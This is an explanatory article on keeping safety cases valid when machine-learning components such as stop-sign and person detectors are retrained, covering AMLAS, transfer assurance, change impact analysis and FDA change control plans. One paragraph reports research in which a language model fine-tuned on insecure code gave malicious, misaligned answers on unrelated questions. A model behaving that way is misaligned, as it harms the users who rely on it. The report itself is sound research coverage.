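# Updating Safety Rules and Reusing Safety Designs for AI Components That Are Retrained

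## Learned components, retraining and how safety is argued

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car, the image classifier in a radiology device and the grasping controller of a warehouse robot. Makers usually retrain such a component before long, either from scratch or by fine-tuning it (continuing to train the existing version) on new data. The new version has the same types of input and output but behaves somewhat differently. Such a change is called a data-driven update.

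Safety engineering was developed for parts that don't change. Engineers work out how a design could hurt someone, write down what each part must do to prevent it, test the part against those requirements, and keep the results as proof. After a part is updated with new data, these records still describe the old version. Makers of vehicles, robots and medical devices face disputed questions about how much of the record still holds and how to find out.

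### Why makers retrain, and what a small change disturbs

Some retraining is needed because no data set covers everything a component will encounter. A self-driving car, for example, will meet kinds of vehicle that were not in its training images. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore says that any system in an open environment needs a permanent loop in which engineers detect the novelty, collect examples of it, retrain the perception and adjust the planning to match. Retraining may also be needed when a component's surroundings change or it moves to different ones. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital often makes more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients. Engineers call this mismatch between the training data and the data a system meets in use "distribution shift".

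Developers also retrain a component when they discover a fault. One classifier meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears. Developers can fix such a shortcut by breaking the accidental link in the training data and retraining. They may also retrain a component for a new use. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) starts a car's traffic-sign detector from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck.

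All of a neural network's abilities share one large set of numerical weights, and a great many of those weights contribute to every answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. An adjustment that corrects the answer for a forklift at dusk also changes the answer for a cyclist at noon. The change is usually very small, but it can reverse an answer that was a close call. *Hidden technical debt in machine learning systems* states this principle as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and applies it to training settings as well as input signals. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the altered lines and follow what depends on them, but retraining changes the weights without leaving a comparable way to trace the effects.

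The size of the disturbance depends on the task. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small networks on nine chemistry benchmarks, drawing a new training set from the same pool each time. Two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, yet they gave different answers for 8.0 to 21.8% of the test molecules. On BACE, a benchmark with two classes, the accuracies differed by 1.8 points and the answers by 16.1%. If the more accurate network replaced the other, it would therefore get roughly 7% of the test molecules wrong that the old one got right. Engineers call these cases negative flips. These figures probably overstate the effect of a routine update, because the training sets were small (304 to 4,658 molecules) and any two draws had only about 40% of the pool in common, whereas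 a maker who adds a few hundred images keeps nearly all the old ones. Still, a small change in accuracy is poor evidence that a model's behaviour has changed little.

Something similar happens with ordinary product updates. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that compares successive versions of text classifiers on inputs with small changes that should not affect the classification. In a pilot with 81 comparisons, the tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some regressions occurred even though overall accuracy had improved. A better model can also cause problems because its users are used to the old version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a doctor who enters the same values before and after an update and gets a different diagnosis. The joint performance of doctor and model can drop until the doctor has learned how the new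 version behaves.

Retraining can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the new training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. On a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code, the new version gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The same training with secure code had no comparable effect. The robustness of the finding is disputed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and its cause as an open question. Betley and colleagues also chose harmful data on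 purpose, and results from a chatbot shouldn't be used to predict how a vehicle's brakes will behave.

### From a hazard to something a test can check

A safety requirement states what a system or component must or must not do to keep a named hazard acceptably unlikely. In the car industry, two standards govern how engineers write these requirements. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short without any fault, such as when glare blinds a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how developers use it with the other two. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as running from hazards specific to AI behaviour, through the quality of training and test data, to monitoring in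 service.

Hawkins traces one hazard from the whole vehicle down to the detection of individual signs. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, so the vehicle-level analysis starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs the car is expected to pass in that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one of them. If the limit were one miss and the car passed 500 signs, the chance would be 1 in 500. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the system's architect decides how many frames must contain a detection before the car responds. How early the detection must come depends on the stopping distance, which depends on assumptions about top speed and the worst braking on a bad road.

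The learned component must therefore detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. Another requirement is that the detected position be within 1.2 metres of the true one. False detections need a limit too, because a car that stops for no reason risks a rear-end collision, but the wording of this limit is ambiguous. Where no sign exists, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which could mean that it must be right in over 99% of such frames, or merely that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. A tester would have to settle which meaning applies before starting.

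The next step turns all three requirements into a score that developers can compute. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90 across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of up to half of it. Two versions can both reach 0.90 while one misses more signs and the other raises more false alarms, so Hawkins wants a separate justification that the threshold satisfies the three requirements. Retraining may change the mix of errors, in which case the old justification may no longer hold.

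Requirements on the data come next. The images must show signs found on UK roads, but the roughly 52,000 images came from Germany, so the developers remove the signs that do not apply. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. Then people outside the development team assemble a verification set with extra images at the extremes. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model keeps its 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If fog on the road can be thicker than that, the developers may have to return to an earlier step and agree to limit the car to driving in fog up to a certain level.

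That last move changes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, speeds, weather and users. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in simulation and has a very narrow ODD. The system is designed for a rural single-lane road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers chose ideal conditions so that they could complete the safety argument. Keeping a system inside its ODD is a separate problem. The National Academies point out that a detector for fog or darkness may itself be a learned component and make mistakes.

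SMIRK also shows the two forms a safety requirement can take. Its developers began with two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. For the first, they set limits that can be tested before release, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. Other parts of the design operate while the car drives. Ordinary code calculates the time to collision from radar data and uses the pedestrian detector when that time is under 4 seconds. Another check rejects physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. A safety rule is a safety requirement in a form that engineers can check or enforce while the system runs.

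Such chains are weakest at the top, where the vehicle's acceptable risk has to be broken down into error rates for the component. Hawkins gives no figure for the permissible misses per 1,000 miles and does not calculate the 95% from one. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing that this breakdown has already been done. According to the paper, it is missing for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves under set conditions with a driver ready to take over.

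### A factory vehicle as an illustration

In an invented example, a vehicle carries parts through a factory hall at 2 m/s, and a camera with a learned person detector triggers its emergency brake. The reaction takes 0.5 s from when a person is in view at the critical distance to when the brakes engage, and the vehicle rolls 2 × 0.5 = 1 m in that time. Braking at 2 m/s² then takes another 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 m, so the vehicle stops in 2 m.

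The hazard is that the vehicle strikes a person. The system requirement is that the vehicle stops before it reaches anyone in its path. The detector requirement is that it misses a person in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. An encounter is one occasion on which a person is in the path, and a miss means that the detector has not detected the person in time for the vehicle to stop from 2 m away. The safety rule is to brake fully whenever the detector reports a person in the path at 2 m or less. This rule leaves no margin and assumes that the person stands still; a real designer would add a margin and allow for the person moving.

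The requirement is per encounter, whereas SMIRK's 7% miss rate is per image, and simple arithmetic can't convert one to the other. Misses in successive images are not independent, because a person in an unusual pose is hard to detect in every image, so the chance of three in a row is not the roughly 0.03% that independence would give. The maker therefore has to test whole encounters. About 3,000 independent encounters without a miss would support the 1-in-1,000 figure with 95% confidence.

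### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. A safety case also includes context and assumptions, and in practice much of the trouble after an update starts with these two because they are easy to write down once and forget.

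| Part | What it is | In the factory vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The detector misses at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim | Staged encounters resemble real ones, so the miss rate in tests is a fair estimate of the rate in service |
| Evidence | Test results, analyses, records from service | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss |
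| Context | The use and surroundings for which the claim holds | This hall, its normal lighting, speeds up to 2 m/s |
| Assumption | Something the argument relies on without proving it | The floor is dry enough for braking at 2 m/s² |

A full safety case has many claims, each resting on smaller ones. SMIRK's developers built theirs with AMLAS, a step-by-step method for arguing the safety of learned components. Lee and colleagues write that in classical engineering, a safety case is largely settled once the system has passed validation, and nobody needs to reopen it until the next design change or certification. The case for an AI system needs reopening more often, because fine-tuning shifts the risks and, where a product depends on another company's model, the supplier may change that model without notice. The product's owner therefore cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes.

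### What an update can put out of date

When a component is retrained, the evidence is the first part of its safety argument to become outdated. The 3,000 encounters tested the factory vehicle's detector with its old weights. After retraining, the claim of 1 miss in 1,000 may still be true, but the tests were done on a different detector.

A rule can fail even when the detector improves. Suppose the new version is a larger network that misses fewer people but takes 0.3 s longer to produce a result. The vehicle then rolls 1.6 m before it begins to brake and needs a total of 2.6 m to stop. The requirement is still to stop before reaching the person, but under the rule of braking at 2 m, the vehicle reaches the person at about 1.5 m/s.

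The requirement itself can also be wrong. For example, the maker retrains the detector so that the vehicle can also work in the packing hall, where it meets 100 people a day instead of 10. A rate of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters used to allow one miss in 100 days and now allows one in 10. The detector still meets its requirement, but the requirement no longer keeps the hazard as unlikely as the maker judged acceptable. Experience in service can also show that a requirement is wrong, even if the vehicle stays where it is. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements from several sources, including shortcomings found in operation.

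Repeating the detector's accuracy tests would address only the first of these failures. The maker also needs to recalculate the braking distance and reassess the hazard in the packing hall. A maker who only reruns tests after each update will miss the other two failures.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) take the strictest view in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, concluding that engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining finely enough and must revalidate the whole learned system every time. Others use change impact analysis to work out which requirements, claims and pieces of evidence a change makes doubtful, and reassess only those. In medicine, a regulator can authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with a device, and the maker may then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. Some designers prefer to keep safety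 in explicit rules outside the learned component, for instance with a safety shield, a mechanism that replaces an unsafe action with one the rules allow. Makers who move into a new use hope to reuse much of an old safety design, sometimes as a safety argument pattern, an outline that engineers fill in for each system.

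## Reassessing the whole model, or only what the change affects

After a data-driven update, the maker can treat the new version as a new component and rebuild the safety case from scratch, in line with the strict view of Morikawa and Matsubara. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) write in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that current practice would also require this, but they consider it disproportionate when the change is small. They propose transfer assurance, in which the maker keeps part of the safety case fixed after retraining and reassesses only the rest.

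The same University of York researchers also helped develop AMLAS, the step-by-step method behind SMIRK's safety case. AMLAS sets out what a complete reassessment involves, so it is a good basis for judging what a partial one would leave out.

### Repeating all six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS runs alongside the development of a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages with 18 activities. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a safety argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). GSN is a standard way of drawing a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

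In Stage 1, the team sets the scope by describing the component's job, the system around it and the environment, and by recording which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component. None of this depends on machine learning, so the same requirements would apply to a hand-programmed detector. If a car maker retrains a stop-sign detector for the same car on the same roads, repeating this stage will usually confirm the old text, but not always. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate cancer decision-support system whose deployment revealed hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design, such as a correct classification with too few annotations on the tissue map, so the hazard analysis had to be reviewed.

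Stage 2 turns those requirements into targets for the model, such as Hawkins's score of 0.90 across listed conditions. The 2025 version also clarifies Hawkins's ambiguous limit on false stop signs by requiring the chance of reporting a sign that isn't there to be below 1% per frame. Domain experts review the targets, or the team simulates a vehicle whose detector just meets them. The score is difficult to justify because it measures position by the overlap of boxes in the image, whereas the requirement is in metres. The team has to relate the two using the development images, and check that relation again if the images change.

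Stage 3 covers the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the stop-sign example, the developers merge several rare wildlife signs into one class and discard some of the many speed-limit signs to balance the classes. An update that adds a few thousand speed-limit images could upset this balance even if every new label is correct. A complete reassessment would catch the imbalance because the team rechecks the whole data set, not just the new part.

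Stage 4 is training, which is partly random, so every run produces a different model. The developers log their choices and choose a model that meets the requirements and has a good balance between missed signs and false detections. They have to choose again after retraining.

In stage 5, independent testers run the model on the verification set and may add a mathematical proof. A tool called DeepCert can prove that haze below a certain level will not make the model misclassify any image in the set. Such a proof applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds when they change. These proofs also don't yet scale to networks as large as those in many industrial products.

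In Stage 6, the team puts the model into the vehicle. It records and checks each of its assumptions about the hardware, sensors and software libraries. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, so the team reruns the verification tests on that computer. Paterson and colleagues state that this stage applies to every update as well as to the first release.

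Stages 4 to 6 concern one model, so any retraining affects them. The strict approach differs from transfer assurance mainly in stages 1 to 3, where the team must redo work that the retraining may not have affected. In return, the maker doesn't need to work out how far the effects of a change reach. If an engineer wrongly believes that an update affects only one kind of sign, a complete reassessment has a good chance of exposing the mistake.

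Picardi and colleagues call the rework costly and time-consuming, but neither they nor Paterson and colleagues give a figure. Most of the rework is skilled labour, such as checking labels, reviewing requirements and assembling test data that the developers haven't seen. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, it had the most trouble with stages 1 and 2, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. This case suggests that a partial reassessment could avoid repeating some of the hardest work, since a routine retraining would leave much of that agreement intact.

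Teams have also used AMLAS for SMIRK and, in full, for a wildfire alert system. It has informed guidance for British defence and health services. These projects show that people can build a safety case this way, but they include no comparison with systems built by another method and no record of how much effort a second pass takes. Paterson and colleagues describe their stop-sign detector as an illustration and say that an evaluation through research case studies is still under way.

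### Transfer assurance, step by step

Transfer assurance begins before any retraining. Once the first safety case is complete, the team searches the case's evidence, assumptions, context and justifications for conditions that would invalidate the argument if they changed. The team then builds monitors for those conditions and records why each monitor exists.

Picardi and colleagues give the example of an object classifier with an accuracy of 0.87. Its safety case is acceptable because the vehicle meets the object only once in 10 hours of operation, so the classifier makes a mistake about once in 77 hours. If the object became five times as common, a mistake would occur about every 15 hours, even though the model's accuracy had not changed. A monitor therefore counts how often the classifier reports the object and raises an alarm when the frequency shifts. The count comes from the same classifier,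 so a fault that makes it overlook the object would also lower the count. Another example is a speech recogniser trained on adult voices. Its safety case lists this as context, so the system needs a monitor that recognises when the speaker is not an adult.

Cameras are harder to monitor. Software can't easily tell that the images have drifted away from the training data, and while the system is running, nobody is there to say what the right answer was. Picardi and colleagues suggest several ways around this:

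- **Agreement between sensors.** A farming drone has a camera with six channels. If channels 1, 3 and 4 report a certain result, channel 2 should agree with a probability of 0.98. A fall in agreement suggests that conditions have changed.
- **A direct measurement of the condition.** If tests have shown how fog reduces a sign detector's accuracy, a moisture sensor can indicate when the car has left the safe range.
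- **Knowledge of the place.** A car on a British motorway is unlikely to meet a 30 mph sign, so when GPS confirms the location, the monitor can count such a detection as false.
- **Physical consistency.** A pedestrian can't vanish between two frames or jump across the scene.

When a monitor raises an alarm, or when a developer wants a better model, someone has to work out how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues give this task to a human assessor rather than to software. The assessor consults the safety case and the note explaining the monitor, decides which claims the change makes doubtful, and sets out the reasoning in a change impact report. A reviewer can follow that reasoning later, but the method includes no independent check that the assessor has found every doubtful claim.

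The maker next chooses an update strategy, which may not require retraining. For example, if fog causes the trouble, the maker can keep the vehicle out of fog and narrow the safety case to match. If retraining is necessary, the maker should plan it to limit the later assurance work. This idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers freeze many of a network's layers and train only the remaining ones on new data. If the system has to recognise a new subclass of an object it already knows, the team collects a small set of images, relabels some old ones and justifies both steps. New assurance work on the historic data and the frozen layers "may be unnecessary". The team then repeats only the affected AMLAS activities, updates the monitors to fit the new assumptions and returns the system to service.

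An alarm can mean that part of the argument is already false while the system is still running. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which describes a life cycle for the safety arguments of automated vehicles, says that an argument should never be invalid after deployment. A maker that takes this literally can't just wait for the retrained model. It has to either restrict the system at once or set its alarms to go off while the claims still hold. The paper also says that new laws, standards and safety mechanisms can require updates to the argument, and monitors on the vehicle would not detect any of these.

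*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* is a concept paper. Its examples are hypothetical, and it includes no experiment that retrains a model and compares a partial reassessment with a complete one. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guidance on whether a maker whose model is weak on one subclass should gather data, relabel it or restrict the system's use. They also have no strategy yet for the partial assurance of models that learn incrementally, which is central to their proposal. Two years later, Paterson and colleagues still listed continuous assurance through a system's life as future work.

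Freezing layers also avoids only part of the reassessment. The frozen layers compute the same intermediate results as before, but these results then pass through the retrained layers, so the answer to any input can change. A team may have good reason not to re-examine how it trained the frozen layers, but it would still have to test the finished model on old situations as well as new ones.

### Searching the argument for affected claims

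A real safety case can have hundreds of claims, and an assessor who reads through them all may overlook one. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that researchers at Fraunhofer and Siemens built for this problem. Their example is an automated factory vehicle with vision-based emergency braking. Factories differ in corridor width, vehicle speed and other conditions, so moving the vehicle to another shop floor can invalidate an argument that held on the old one. The researchers attach descriptive tags to each assumption and piece of evidence in the GSN tree and store everything in a database. An engineer who plans a change searches for the relevant tags, and the tool highlights the places to check.

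They also try to write each assumption or piece of evidence as a formula or a measurable quantity. Consider the claim that a false alarm is a nuisance and not a danger. It depends on nobody running into the vehicle from behind when it stops for no reason. In simplified notation, the assumption is:

*If d(t) ≥ b, and the detector raises a false alarm at time t, and sensor fusion also indicates an object close ahead, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T.*

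Here *d* is the distance to whatever is following, *b* is the follower's longest braking distance and *T* is the longest time the vehicle needs to brake. The assumption is that a follower that keeps its distance will not hit the vehicle while the vehicle brakes. Its tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". If the factory buys heavier tow tractors, the engineer can find this assumption by searching for "braking distance", then enter the new value and check whether the statement still holds. A computer can check simple arithmetic with one line of code, but complicated formulas require an automatic theorem prover.

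If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer updates the stored numbers and closes the task. Cheng and colleagues add that it may be wise to repeat some tests even then, because arguments can have gaps. If some evidence has become invalid, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Some changes don't fit the structure of the old argument at all. For example, if a maker replaces a detector that draws boxes around objects with a network that labels every pixel, the team has to rework the argument because the new network can fail in different ways.

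Cheng and colleagues built a working prototype, but they did not measure how many affected claims it finds or how much time it saves. They recommend it mainly for early prototyping. Its obvious weakness is that a search finds only what someone has tagged. If nobody tagged an assumption about the follower's brakes, the search returns nothing, just as it would if the change affected no claims.

Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components*, automate part of the analysis for one kind of argument, namely that a component's developers had sufficient data. When the inputs that the component will meet change, their method traces the qualitative and quantitative effects on data sets and performance requirements, and recommends a response to the safety engineer. They built it into FASTEN, a safety engineering environment,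 and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

The drawback of specialising in this way is that the procedure works with one specific template for learned components, as *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) notes. The paper contrasts this with a method by Annable and others in which engineers must inspect the results by hand to remove false positives. False positives appear to be a common problem. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina which found that change impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic and that maintaining safety cases is still mostly manual, expensive and prone to error. An overly pessimistic analysis is safe, but if it marks most of the tree as doubtful, the maker still has to do a complete reassessment.

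### A fixed structure with new numbers

The search would be easier if the maker knew beforehand which parts of the argument retraining could change. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, designed a template that identifies these parts for the perception components of automated vehicles. The argument's structure depends on the task, such as detecting other vehicles, and stays the same whichever model performs it. After retraining, the maker recomputes only the error rates per frame and uses them to calculate the limits on the higher claims.

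Salay and colleagues' case study uses PointPillars, an object detector for laser scans, in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h. The car's tracking software stops tracking the vehicle once the detector has missed it in 9 consecutive frames. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to work out that, in the worst case, a 0.48 s pause in braking (5 frames at 10 frames per second) leads to a crash. For a crash to happen, the detector must therefore miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames, and the longest approach contains 55.

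On 1,479 frames from a public driving data set, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2% of the time. Salay and colleagues raise this to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If the misses are independent, the chance of a dangerous sequence, meaning 14 or more misses in 55 frames, is then about 1.15 in 100,000. In crowded scenes the detector missed 4.5% of the time, but they had only 67 such frames, so the allowance for error raises the rate to 11% and the chance of a dangerous sequence to about 2 in 1,000. Weighting each kind of scene by how often it occurs gives an upper limit of about 1 dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. Nearly nine tenths of this comes from the crowded scenes, so the maker could lower the limit more easily by testing more crowded frames than by improving the detector.

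Suppose the maker retrains the detector, and the miss rate in ordinary scenes rises from 5.2 to 6.0% on the same frames. With the allowance for error, the new rate is 7.6%. The chance of a dangerous sequence in those scenes goes up fourfold, to about 4.6 in 100,000, and the total for all approaches rises by about a third. A change of less than one percentage point per frame can therefore matter a good deal for the vehicle. An engineer can do this calculation in minutes once the new detector has processed the frames.

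The example demonstrates the method but does not prove that the car is safe. It covers only one hazard. If there were a junction every 500 m with a stopped vehicle at each, the result would allow up to one crash in about 5,000 km, which would be unacceptable on a public road. Salay and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions, for instance that every sequence of 14 misses ends in a crash, so the true rate would be lower.

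A more serious doubt is whether only the error rates need recomputing. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, and Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for unusual cars, much as it does for people in unusual poses. How strongly the misses cluster depends on the model. A retrained detector could have the same miss rate per frame but make most of its errors on a few strange vehicles, and the formula would give a number that is far too low. The list of difficult conditions could also change, since a new version might perform well in crowds and badly in glare. The maker would have to check the formula and the list of conditions as well as the rates.

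### Reopening claims and closing them again

Once the maker knows which claims are doubtful, it has to decide how to repair them and in what order. For this, Abeywickrama and colleagues propose that engineers tag each claim in the GSN tree during design with an estimate of what it would cost to produce its evidence again. Engineers can also set a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and the software reopens the claim if monitoring in service lowers the confidence below that level.

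When the system changes, the team collects the differences between the models, the monitor logs, any incident reports and the reopened claims. It then sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Invalid and uncertain claims go on a list, ordered by the effort they require and their importance for safety, and each gets a plan that specifies a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Proofs that take little effort can run automatically, while engineers handle high-stakes claims. When new evidence is in place, the team closes the claim, gives it a new version number and adjusts its monitors' thresholds. The "uncertain" category is useful for retrained models because engineers often can't tell whether a claim still holds and shouldn't have to guess.

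Most of this has not been built so far. Abeywickrama and colleagues built the part that works during design, a plug-in that reruns a model checker whenever an engineer saves changed properties and then regenerates the matching part of the argument. Engineers still insert the tags by hand. The example is an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, with a safety controller made of ordinary programmed rules. The team leaves learned components to future work, along with the software for sorting claims and regenerating evidence after a change. A model checker can examine every state of a small rule-based controller, so regenerating its evidence is quick. The evidence for a learned component usually consists of tests, and a plug-in can't run those that require staging encounters in a factory.

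Lee and colleagues add a precaution that doesn't depend on the analysis being correct. Their pattern for AI systems that keep changing includes an argument that the maker controls updates and can return to the previous version. It also requires all evidence to have a date and a link to earlier versions, so that nobody mistakes a result from the old model for one from the new model.

Another way to limit the repair work is to keep the boundary around the component unchanged. Engineers can write a contract that lists the conditions the component relies on and the properties its outputs must have, such as a maximum error in position and a maximum response time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an updated component demonstrably meets the same contract, and its outputs keep the same meaning for the software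 that uses them, the maker may not have to verify the complete system again. If the boundary itself changes, several claims that depend on it can fail. Even when the contract stays the same, someone still has to show that the new component meets it, which for a neural network again means testing, so the saving is in the rest of the system. Zheng and colleagues present their work as a research agenda and call for stronger theories of how to reassess a system in parts after an update.

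### One retraining of the factory vehicle

The safety case for the invented factory vehicle covers one hall at speeds of up to 2 m/s, and the vehicle's detector may miss at most 1 person in 1,000 encounters. Suppose the factory adds a coating line to the hall, and one person in ten now wears white hooded coveralls. The detector has never encountered such clothing. Nobody had written down an assumption about clothes, so the team had not built a monitor for them. A more general monitor, which compares the camera with a laser scanner, raises the alarm. In the first week it records several cases where the scanner registered a person-sized object and the detector detected nobody.

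The maker first bars the vehicle from the aisles around the coating line and restricts people in coveralls to those aisles. It then adds images of people in coveralls to the old training data and retrains the last layers of the network. An engineer goes through the safety case and sorts its parts.

| Part of the safety case | What the maker does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard: the vehicle strikes a person | Keeps it | Same vehicle, same hall |
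| Limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters | Keeps it | The vehicle still meets 10 people a day |
| Assumption that the floor allows braking at 2 m/s² | Keeps it | The detector has no influence on the floor or the brakes |
| Checks on the labels of the old images | Keeps them | The images and labels are the same |
| Evidence for the miss rate | Retests | The old tests concern the old weights |
| Reaction time of 0.5 s, and with it the rule of braking at 2 m | Retests | The new version may run at a different speed on the vehicle's computer |
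| Claim that false alarms are harmless | Retests | The new version may brake for white packaging |
| Context of the safety case | Rewrites it | It must now mention clothing |
| Data requirements | Rewrites them | They must demand enough images of coveralls |
| Argument that staged encounters resemble real ones | Rewrites it | The old encounters included nobody in coveralls |
| Monitors | Rewrites them | A new one should detect other unfamiliar clothing |

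The maker saves the work on the requirements and on the old images, but still has to run the staged encounters, because the retraining could have changed how the detector responds to people in ordinary clothes too. At two minutes each, 3,000 encounters take 100 hours, which is probably the largest part of the work.

Testing in proportion to the change may even require more tests than before, if a small change brings in a new group of people. If one person in ten wears coveralls, only 300 of 3,000 encounters involve them. A detector that missed 1 in 100 of these people would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 encounters without an error, and its misses in this group alone would reach the overall limit of 1 in 1,000. To show that people in coveralls are as well protected as everyone else, the maker needs about 3,000 encounters with them. Together with the 2,700 encounters with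 people in ordinary clothes, this makes 5,700 encounters, or 190 hours.

The engineer's decision to keep the hazard analysis could also be a mistake. A hood narrows the wearer's view and muffles sound, so people in coveralls may be more likely to step in front of the vehicle at the last moment, but the rule of braking at 2 m assumes that the person stands still. A team that repeated stage 1 of AMLAS would describe the hall and its people again and might notice this problem. In a partial reassessment, noticing it depends on whether the engineer who writes the change impact report looks beyond the detector.

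## Approving planned changes in advance

In transfer assurance, the maker works out what to retest once a change is due. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets medical device makers decide part of this earlier, because the regulator authorises the planned changes and their tests along with the device.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, explained what such a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the 2025 edition lists the same three parts of a plan and the same three routes to market as the 2024 text.

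### The regulators' case

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily be such a change. If a maker retrained its model every three months and each review also took three months, hospitals would always be one version behind.

Regulators from several countries argue for such plans in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a document of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). They expect patients to get improvements sooner and hospitals to get updates when they won't disrupt work. Authorities would spend less time on repeated submissions for the same device. Makers might also make improvements they had set aside because of cost, such as adapting a model to a local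 or underserved group of patients.

A plan doesn't save the maker much testing. For each change, the FDA wants the maker to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own records. The FDA doesn't review the results before release, but it approves the pass criteria before anyone knows the results, so the maker can't choose criteria that its new model happens to meet. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how well the tests in the plan cover what a reviewer would have looked for.

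### The three parts of a plan

The first part is the description of changes. The FDA recommends that it contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker will be able to test, with a reason for each. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients within the population the device already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether people or software will carry out the update. It must also say whether every device gets the same new version or whether a hospital may get its own.

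The second part is the change protocol, which the FDA calls the "Modification Protocol" and the IMDRF the "Change Plan". In the FDA's version it has four components, and the maker has to work through all four for each change on the list:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect and label new data and keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If the maker wants to use a test set several times, it has to explain how it will stop the developers from gradually learning what is in it.
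- **Retraining.** The maker identifies the parts of the model that may change and what triggers a retraining, for example a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria. It tests the whole device, including functions that the change was not meant to affect.
- **Update procedures.** The maker explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for going back to the previous version.

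The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the latest version and the original. Comparing with the original prevents a gradual decline. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases and the plan lets a new version be up to 2 percentage points worse. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could bring the model down to 80% without failing a test. With the comparison to the original, every version must detect at least 88%.

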